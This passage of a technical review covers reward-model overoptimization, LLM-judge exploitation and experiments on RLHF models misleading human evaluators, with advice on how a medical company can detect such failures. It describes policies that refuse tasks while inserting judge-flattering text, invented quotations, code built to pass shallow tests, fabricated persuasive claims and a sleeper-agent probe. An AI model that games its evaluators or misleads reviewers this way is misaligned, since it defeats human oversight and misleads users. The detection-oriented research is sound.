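In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used an early form of this comparison in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human preference data in half and trained a separate preference model, their name for a reward model, on each half. They then trained policies against one, the "train" model, and scored them with the other, the "test" model. The two models' scores agreed at first, but once the scores were high, the train model gave the policies higher scores than the test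 model did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data, so a mistake common among them would appear in both models. In the notation of the first section, this comparison can reveal errors in M that differ between the two models, but not S or P.

Gao and colleagues plotted the score from their large "gold" reward model against how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained policy, calculates how many times more likely each answer has become since training began, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. A KL of 0 means nothing has changed. At a KL of 4, a typical answer has become about 55 times more likely.

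With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score's rise over the starting policy:

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the reward model can produce in the policy, and β reflects how quickly exploitation reduces that improvement. Both depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, and their values differ between the two methods.

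If α is 1 and β is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run, the gold score is 1.45 above its starting value at d = 2, peaks at 1.79 above it at d = 4.5, and falls back to 1.35 above it at d = 8. At d = 12.2, the policy is no better than when it started. In general, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The small reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so a team that sees only that score can't tell that it should stop.

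Larger policies performed better in these experiments, but the gap between the training and gold scores was about the same size, and the gold score peaked at a similar distance from the starting policy. Penalizing movement away from the starting policy raised the training score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further than best-of-N sampling did for the same amount of improvement or exploitation, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

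The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the formula fit with half the error of a quadratic curve. But a team can't look up α and β for its own raters, so in practice it has to find the peak by measuring it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often takes the reward model as given, without asking how far a policy can safely move on a given amount of preference data.

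### The same curve with LLM judges

Many recent training runs use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each question. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 language models this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 other medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. They used the stronger judge only for these tests because it cost 20 times as much. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then declined, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger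 judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The fall in the held-out score matters more than the gap between the curves, because a judge that was harsher by a constant amount would produce a parallel curve. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this idea by modeling a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. It counts a policy as hacking the reward only when the average bias grows during training.

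This argument doesn't rule out that a stronger judge's errors could change as the policy's style changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also looked at which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly marked as met and how the policy's answers had changed. Both analyses suggested that the answers used template-like shortcuts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated an exploitation rate over each interval of 25 training iterations. At each checkpoint, they listed the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by rubric weight, that all three judges on a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected. It excludes errors that the training judge was already making at the previous checkpoint.

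| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, about two thirds of the policy's newly credited criteria had been credited wrongly, according to the panel. The true share could be higher, because one dissenting judge was enough to exclude a criterion from the count. Results on a separate medical benchmark showed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

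In the run with the stronger training judge, that judge's score and the panel's rose together. This didn't show that the problem was solved, because all the judges used the same rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The three panel members came from different companies and had played no part in training, but they all missed this decline because they had the same instructions.

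The study also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers would have been without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Measuring it costs much less than running three frontier judges, but because it is based on the rubric, it is unlikely to reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

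### A false all-clear

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* contains the clearest case of held-out judges approving a policy that had learned to deceive them. In the result mentioned in the first section, the gold-standard judge's scores fell while the training judge's rose. With somewhat larger training judges that reasoned before grading, both scores rose, which was worse because the policy was now deceiving the gold-standard judge too.

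The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then improved them with reinforcement learning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 test prompts.

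With judges that didn't reason, the results followed Gao and colleagues' curve. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the gold-standard score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell in every case. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent the fall either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising along with the training score. It rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A plot of the two scores would look like successful training.

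The researchers then read the outputs and found that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had stopped doing what users asked. It declined the task and added text aimed at the judge, which misrepresented what the rules allowed and praised the response. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected by hand followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

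The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares two responses instead of scoring one. On the creative writing section, the Llama policy beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the harder general prompts, it scored only 39%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 91% and 86% on the two sections, close to OpenAI's o3. The policies based on the other two models did not do as well.

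Policies trained with the reasoning judges could fool the gold standard, probably because those judges had copied the way it reasons, including its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit a weakness in the judge could then exploit it in the gold standard too. The other experiments in the study fit this explanation. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the imitation step, the resulting policies raised only the training judge's score, as with the judges that didn't reason. Policies trained with judges that had imitated shorter reasoning also got lower gold-standard scores.

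These evaluators were not very independent of one another. The gold-standard judge had supplied the labels for the training judge, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the gold-standard judge. But GPT-4.1 had no part in training, and many teams would have accepted its scores as an outside check. If a held-out evaluator misses the same flaws as the training evaluator, the transfer gap stays small however bad the answers become, so it doesn't reveal the overfitting.

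The deception would have been obvious to anyone who read a few responses, because users weren't getting what they had asked for. Reading a random sample from every checkpoint is therefore worth the small effort, especially after a sudden rise in scores. Reading samples would not be enough for the medical company if its staff had no medical training, because a response that recommends the wrong treatment can read just as well as one that recommends the right one.

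### Gains that carry over

Agreement between training and held-out judges can also mean that the policy has improved. Several studies from 2026 report gains that remained when a different judge scored the outputs, although the strength of the evidence varies.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with a Qwen model as the judge. They then tested it on three benchmarks from other fields:

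| Benchmark | Graded by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Legal reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning about stories | Exact match with the answer | 64.5 | 68.8 |

The last row is the most convincing because exact matching uses no judge that the model could influence. The results come from single training runs, so some of the gain could be due to chance. An earlier Claude model also wrote some of the reference answers behind the training rubrics, so Claude is a slightly less independent judge than it appears.

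A study from the investment company Vanguard found much smaller gains. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Adding a rubric based on experts' judgments to the reward raised the average score of the final answers from 0.743 to 0.755, according to two judges from other model families that were not given the rubric. These scores compare two trained models, so they don't show how either one compares with the untrained model. But both judges were given the correct answer, which makes them harder to mislead, and both preferred every model trained with the rubric.

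A large gain in a held-out judge's scores is weaker evidence of improvement if that judge helped create the training judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy whose score from the held-out judge, GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. GPT-4o had also labelled the data for the small judge that supplied the reward, so errors the small judge had learned from it would raise the policy's scores from both judges. The researchers therefore compared 100 pairs of answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and preferred the trained policy's answer in 72. The policy's accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions also rose, from 33.5% to 38.8%. The policy seems to have improved, but by much less than GPT-4o's scores alone would suggest.

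The choice of training judge can affect how much a model improves. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges and kept the rubrics fixed. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. In science, the trained models scored between 0.345 and 0.406. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced nearly the best medical model but the worst science model, so a judge that worked well in one field did not necessarily work well in the other.

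Some of these differences depend on the test conditions. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B learned to write very long answers. 97% of its answers reached 4,000 characters, compared with 4% for the untrained model. When it had room to finish its answers, it scored 0.322 on the medical benchmark, well above the untrained model. On a sample of the same benchmark with a much lower length limit, it scored 0.208 and the untrained model scored 0.266. The medical company should therefore test its checkpoints with the product's length limit.

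GPT-4o mini was the training judge behind the declines in the two rubric studies above, but here it produced the best medical model by a small margin. It also graded the medical benchmark. The rankings stayed similar when a model from another family regraded the answers, so self-preference probably isn't the whole explanation. The studies also used different policies and different ways of scoring a rubric. Nobody can currently predict from the choice of judge how far a policy can train against it before the training and held-out scores diverge.

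### Why accuracy on old answers gives no warning

The experiments above suggest that testing a judge or reward model once before training, on answers with known labels, may not be enough to replace comparing scores during training. In the Meta and Yale study, a judge that didn't reason but had a rubric agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Even so, the gold-standard scores of policies trained against it eventually fell. Xie and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers than their 1.7-billion-parameter judge, but the policy trained with the larger judge scored 0.506, against 0.643 with the smaller one. The larger judge gave too many answers nearly the same high reward, which left the policy little to learn from.

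*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows most clearly what goes wrong, using simulated robots that plan by search. At each moment, the robot takes a plan from a policy that imitates earlier behaviour and generates 256 random variations on it. A reward model trained on comparisons of short recordings rates each variation, and the robot acts on an average of the variations, weighted towards the best-rated ones. The harder the robot searches, the more weight the top-rated variations get.

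One task was to open a drawer. With 500 labelled comparisons, the scorer picked the better recording in 88% of pairs that it had not trained on. Among the planner's own 256 proposals, however, the correlation between its ratings and the true outcomes was only 0.07. If both are normally distributed, the share of pairs that a scorer puts in the right order is

½ + arcsin(correlation) / π

which here comes to 52%, or barely better than a coin toss. The imitation policy opened the drawer every time when it ran without any search. With hard search, the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs.

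The two figures differ because the recordings varied a lot in quality, while the planner's proposals were all slight variations on one competent plan. Telling a good attempt from a bad one is easier than ranking several decent ones. A medical chatbot's reward model shows the same gap if its test set contains answers from weak early models.

Human labels made this worse. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of recordings without knowing which was better, and could answer "can't tell". The choices this person made were right 97.6% of the time. The scorer trained on them had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but hard search with it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The 55 pairs marked "can't tell" were important because a search needs to rank close pairs, which people tend to skip. When the researchers trained a scorer on all 300 pairs in the true order, hard search opened the drawer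 in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they left out 55 random pairs, but the drawer never opened when they left out the 55 undecided pairs.

Bakshi and Bose prove how this correlation determines the effect of search. If the planner weights its proposals by e^(η × rating), then increasing η improves the average true outcome exactly as long as ratings and true outcomes are positively correlated under the current weights. At first the improvement is approximately

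√2 × correlation × (standard deviation of true outcomes) × d

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. A correlation of 0.07 gives about 0.1 standard deviations of improvement per unit of distance. In another task, with a simulated hopping robot, the correlation was 0.66, which gives about 0.9. That scorer had looked poor on the labelled data, where its correlation with the true reward at each step was just 0.08. So checks on old data can also make a useful scorer look bad.

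The ideal RLHF policy from the second section weights answers by the same kind of exponential formula, so the first part of the proof applies to it too. The relevant correlation is between reward and true quality among answers to the same question, averaged over questions. True quality peaks when this correlation, weighted by how much the answers vary, falls to zero. The medical company can check this at each checkpoint by having the chatbot write two answers to each of 100 questions, asking the physicians which is better, and counting how often the training panel or reward model agrees. If they agree on only about 50 of the 100, the chatbot has little left to learn from the reward, and more training will probably just add errors. With 100 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so this test can show whether a reward is useful but can't distinguish a good one from a very good one.

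The test works only if the people doing the checking don't share the reward's mistakes. In an experiment with simulated robots, Bakshi and Bose used 100 comparisons of the planner's own proposals to decide how hard it should search. When the comparisons came from the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's comparisons, it hardly searched at all and opened the drawer in all 10. Ties explain part of the difference, since both researchers called about 70% of the pairs too close to judge. After a statistical correction for ties, the first researcher's comparisons also led to 10 successes out of 10. The experiment was small, but the underlying mathematics doesn't depend on its size or on the use of simulation. A labeller whose mistakes are independent of the scorer's makes the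 scorer look worse than it is, which leads the planner to search less, while one who shares enough of the scorer's mistakes makes it look better than it is.

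## Testing whether human evaluators are being misled

An approval gap can arise simply because training made the model's writing clearer. To find out whether training also made wrong answers more convincing, a team has to show people wrong answers from before and after training and compare how often people accept each set. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind and found a large effect, but other researchers later found problems in the experiment's code that limit what we can conclude.

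### The experiment

The team chose two tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The other was APPS, a set of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the human-written tests for its problem, 34 on average.

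The models had about 7 billion parameters. After a stage of imitation, the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning with three different rewards. Two were for reading and came from reward models. One model was task-specific and had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments. The other was general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. The third reward, for programming, was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests in the suite and 0 otherwise. This was crude, like the evaluators' own method in a pilot study, where they checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

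For the reading task, the team hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. It kept 35 after a practice round, dropping people who were very inaccurate or who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, it kept 10 of 20 students, dropping those who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's opinions. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than typical paid raters. Readers had three minutes per answer and could see the whole passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

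The evaluators judged both versions' answers to 250 questions in each setting. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, which left about 100 wrong answers per version.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
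| **False positive rate** | **41.0% → 65.1%** | **46.7% → 70.2%** | **29.6% → 47.9%** |
| Evaluators who became less accurate | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With about 100 wrong answers per version, each rise in the false positive rate has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the rate clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The evaluators did not simply become more lenient. About half the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in false positives should have raised approval by about 12 points if people had judged correct answers as before. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by only 6 points, which suggests that people also accepted fewer of the correct answers. They also kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained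 model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The 35 readers count as held-out evaluators because none of them had supplied judgments for training, but the trained models still misled them. The programmers are less independent, because the team designed the reward around the habits it had observed in its own evaluators.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

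Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question concerned the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The starting model defended the wrong answer with a general argument about publishers' costs. The trained model defended the same answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The starting model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which people noticed easily. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their causal errors were subtler.

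In programming tasks, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the suite but often failed the evaluator's first test.

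The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on tests. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A model could learn all this from a reward based on only two easy tests.

### A control and a probe

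Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct labels as the reward and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The researchers conclude that flaws in the original rewards led the models to learn to exploit people's weaknesses.

The programming result supports this well, since evaluators' confidence also better predicted whether they were right. The reading result is harder to interpret because the study counted "unsure" as a rejection. The correct labels rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's arguments did not improve, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Weak arguments would therefore have kept the false positive rate low even if the training had not made the model more honest.

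Human tests are slow and expensive, so the team also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its output. Anthropic researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Their probe compares the model's internal activity on a program with its activity on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is helpful and answers yes in one and no in the other. Given a randomly chosen flawed program and a randomly chosen sound one, it ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

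Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings. Their probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did no better than chance on their own model, which was trained on easy tests. A sleeper agent switches to a different behaviour when its trigger appears, which gives a probe something to detect. Their own model may have produced right and wrong programs in much the same way. A detector that works on deliberately planted faults may miss the ones that ordinary training produces, so a good score on a sleeper agent can't replace a test with people.

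### What the models never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. They describe these problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR.

They first became suspicious when they repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Even the starting model that the original team had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

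This happened because the code cut off each story after about 480 tokens during reinforcement learning, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no in 86 to 88% of cases. It seems to have been a competent judge, because it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

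The reward models had even less information. They were given the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. They couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy usually couldn't work out the correct answer and would have received little reward for finding it, but it could still increase its reward by arguing better.

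The programming setting had a milder version of the issue. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input, so their endings were cut off. The policy's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and gave the reward model a new prompt. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, and the reward hacking disappeared.

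Another run contradicts the researchers' summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The older model or the original prompts must therefore have contributed too, though the researchers did not test the two separately. The new reward prompt, for example, describes a system that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, which would make invented quotations less likely to earn a high reward.

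Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. In the original human study, approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A training run could therefore fall outside this definition and still produce a model that misleads people.

They did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two settings. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had an academic budget.

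### The reply, and what survives

The original team replied that it had deliberately built the flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed human supervision. It argued that real evaluators don't have time to check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for them. It had never instructed its models to deceive anyone, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. Cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to do it. The team accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable, but stood by its conclusion.

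The argument about evaluators is reasonable up to a point, because many real raters judge answers without the information needed to check them. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the team modelled this setup on an earlier reading study in which people had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The argument also doesn't justify hiding the relevant text from the policy, the model that has to give the answers. A company that wants correct answers would not knowingly do this, and the original paper didn't mention that it had happened.

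Nobody has disputed the human measurements. The evaluators had the full passage or could run the code, and they accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting ones. So reinforcement learning against a flawed reward can produce a model that fools people who had no part in the training. For the reading task, the evidence no longer supports the claim that this happens in a standard, sound pipeline. The one attempt to repair the setup produced a model that improved, but nobody knows how people would have judged its remaining errors.

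The programming result is better supported. Its reward imitated how evaluators actually checked programs, and even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the shortened inputs explained most of the effect. But the experiment had only ten evaluators, and the p-value for the rise in their error rates was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Other tests with people

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant, based on Llama 3 8B, that could see a complete table of each product's features. The customer couldn't see the table and had to ask the assistant. During training, a larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, either straight after the conversation or after finding out whether the product met the customer's needs.

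The researchers then had 200 people use the trained assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
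| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave nearly the same immediate ratings to an assistant that misled them and one that mostly didn't. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The complaint about Wen's policy doesn't apply here, because this assistant could have told the truth. But the training feedback came from simulated customers, and the human study didn't include the assistant from before training. The study therefore shows that the two kinds of feedback led to different results, but not how much worse immediate feedback made the original model.

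The setup deliberately made deception possible by hiding the table from the customer, which is realistic for a shop. Patients who ask a medical chatbot about a drug are in much the same position.

An OpenAI experiment complicates the control that used correct labels. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, especially for problems the model often got wrong. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

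This reward didn't include any evaluator's approval, so the model wasn't exploiting evaluators' weaknesses, yet people still became worse at judging its work. A rise in evaluators' mistakes therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to persuade them. To tell whether its answers are persuasive or just confusing, a team can read them and check the direction of the mistakes. Confusing answers should cause mistakes in both directions, while persuasive ones should mainly increase false positives.

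Training can make models more persuasive when persuasion is the explicit goal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a reward model that learned from over 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's political beliefs. Using this reward model could make chatbots substantially more persuasive to real people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models received a reward only for shifting a receiver's beliefs. Against a stubborn receiver, their fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Both studies rewarded changes of belief directly, so they don't show how often training on ordinary approval has the same effect. Measuring that would require repeating the before-and-after human test with a sound training setup.

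### Running the test

The medical company can run such a test on its own chatbot, but it should first check that the chatbot had enough information to answer correctly. A physician can do this by reading the exact text the chatbot received in training, after any shortening. If the end of the patient's record is missing, the company should fix that bug before running a human study, which would otherwise only measure the bug's consequences. Checking the distribution of answers can also help, as it did when the reading model kept choosing the same letter.

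The company should do the same check for whoever supplies the reward. It may deliberately withhold the patient's record from raters because the real users won't see it either. In that case, the test will measure how far the chatbot exploits the raters' ignorance, which is useful to know as long as the company describes the result that way.

Comparing all the wrong answers from before training with all those from after can be misleading, because training may remove the obvious errors first. Suppose the starting chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and the panel accepts 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Training then corrects 40 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else.

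| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| After training | 10 | 50 | 26 of 60 | 43% |

The false positive rate rises by 13 points, even though no error has become more convincing and evaluators accept fewer errors. If the company counts only the questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, the rate is 43% for both versions.

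Some studies instead report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls "false trust". In its experiment, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, people accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. False trust was lowest when they saw the case both for and against an answer. Users can judge from this measure how far to rely on an answer they find convincing, but it also depends on the model's accuracy. If a panel accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, false trust is 33% for a chatbot that is right half the time and 11% for one that is right 80% of the time. The panel is equally easy to fool in both cases, so the false positive rate is the better measure of a change in persuasiveness.

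The order of the answers also matters. In an early pilot that lasted a month, Kirchner and colleagues showed ten contractors solutions from each round of training in sequence. They later warned that practice or fatigue might have affected the results. In the main study, they assigned solutions at random to 75 people, who made nearly 16,000 judgments. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each checkpoint, worked for at most four hours and was not told whether their verdicts were right. The medical company should use the same design, again without showing which version wrote each answer.

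Kirchner and colleagues left out four people whose verdicts were no better than chance. That removes careless workers, but it could also remove the people the trained model fools most. It is safer to test people on separate, obvious errors before the main test and exclude those who miss them, like the attention checks in a planted-error audit.

### Experts, confidence and effort

Physicians should independently decide which answers are wrong, with no time limit and without seeing the panel's verdicts. But they may not agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI responses about mental health. When they rated how well the responses handled boundaries, only about 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. The company should therefore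 count an answer as wrong only if its physicians agree that it is, and report the disputed answers separately.

The two held-out panels suggested earlier, lay raters with more time and physicians under the ordinary time limit, can judge the same answers. If the lay raters catch the errors with extra time, the company can pay for more time. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill or time, so we can't tell from their results which would have helped.

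Evaluators should also say how confident they are, because a confident false positive does more harm than a hesitant one. After model training, readers in Wen's study more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence, and programmers more often did so with 75% confidence. The study's payments make these figures hard to interpret. A programmer earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a mistaken one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers chose these payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as real probabilities.

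A different payment rule makes honesty the best strategy. The company could pay

$9 − $8 × (1 − confidence placed on the correct verdict)²

Someone who is completely unsure then expects $7 for saying so and only $5 for claiming certainty.

The company should also record how much time evaluators spend, which sources they open and which tests they run. If the false positive rate rises while effort falls, the panel may just be tired. If effort stays the same or rises, as it did in Wen's study, the answers have probably become harder to judge. As in the shopping study, the company can also show evaluators the physicians' verdict at the end and ask them to rate the answer again. A large drop in the rating shows that evaluators liked the answer only because they didn't know it was flawed.

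### How many wrong answers

Suppose the panel accepts 30% of the starting chatbot's wrong answers, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 45%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the rise is real. The number of wrong answers needed from each version is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The factor 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Here n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 160.

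This assumes that every verdict is independent. If different people judge the two versions, each person judges ten wrong answers, and two verdicts by one person have a correlation of 0.1, the correction for repeated ratings multiplies the number by 1.9:

| Rise to detect | Wrong answers per version | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 2,610 |
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 670 |
| **30% to 45%** | **160** | **300** |
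| 30% to 50% | 90 | 170 |

The corrected figure for a rise to 45% requires about 30 evaluators per version, or 60 in total. If the same people judge both versions, differences in their general strictness largely cancel out, and the company may need little more than 160. By this standard, Wen's study was large enough to detect a rise of about 20 points but would often have missed one of 10.

Finding the wrong answers takes more work than judging them. If a quarter of the chatbot's answers are wrong, physicians have to check about 640 from each version to find 160 wrong ones, and more if the company uses only questions that both versions got wrong.

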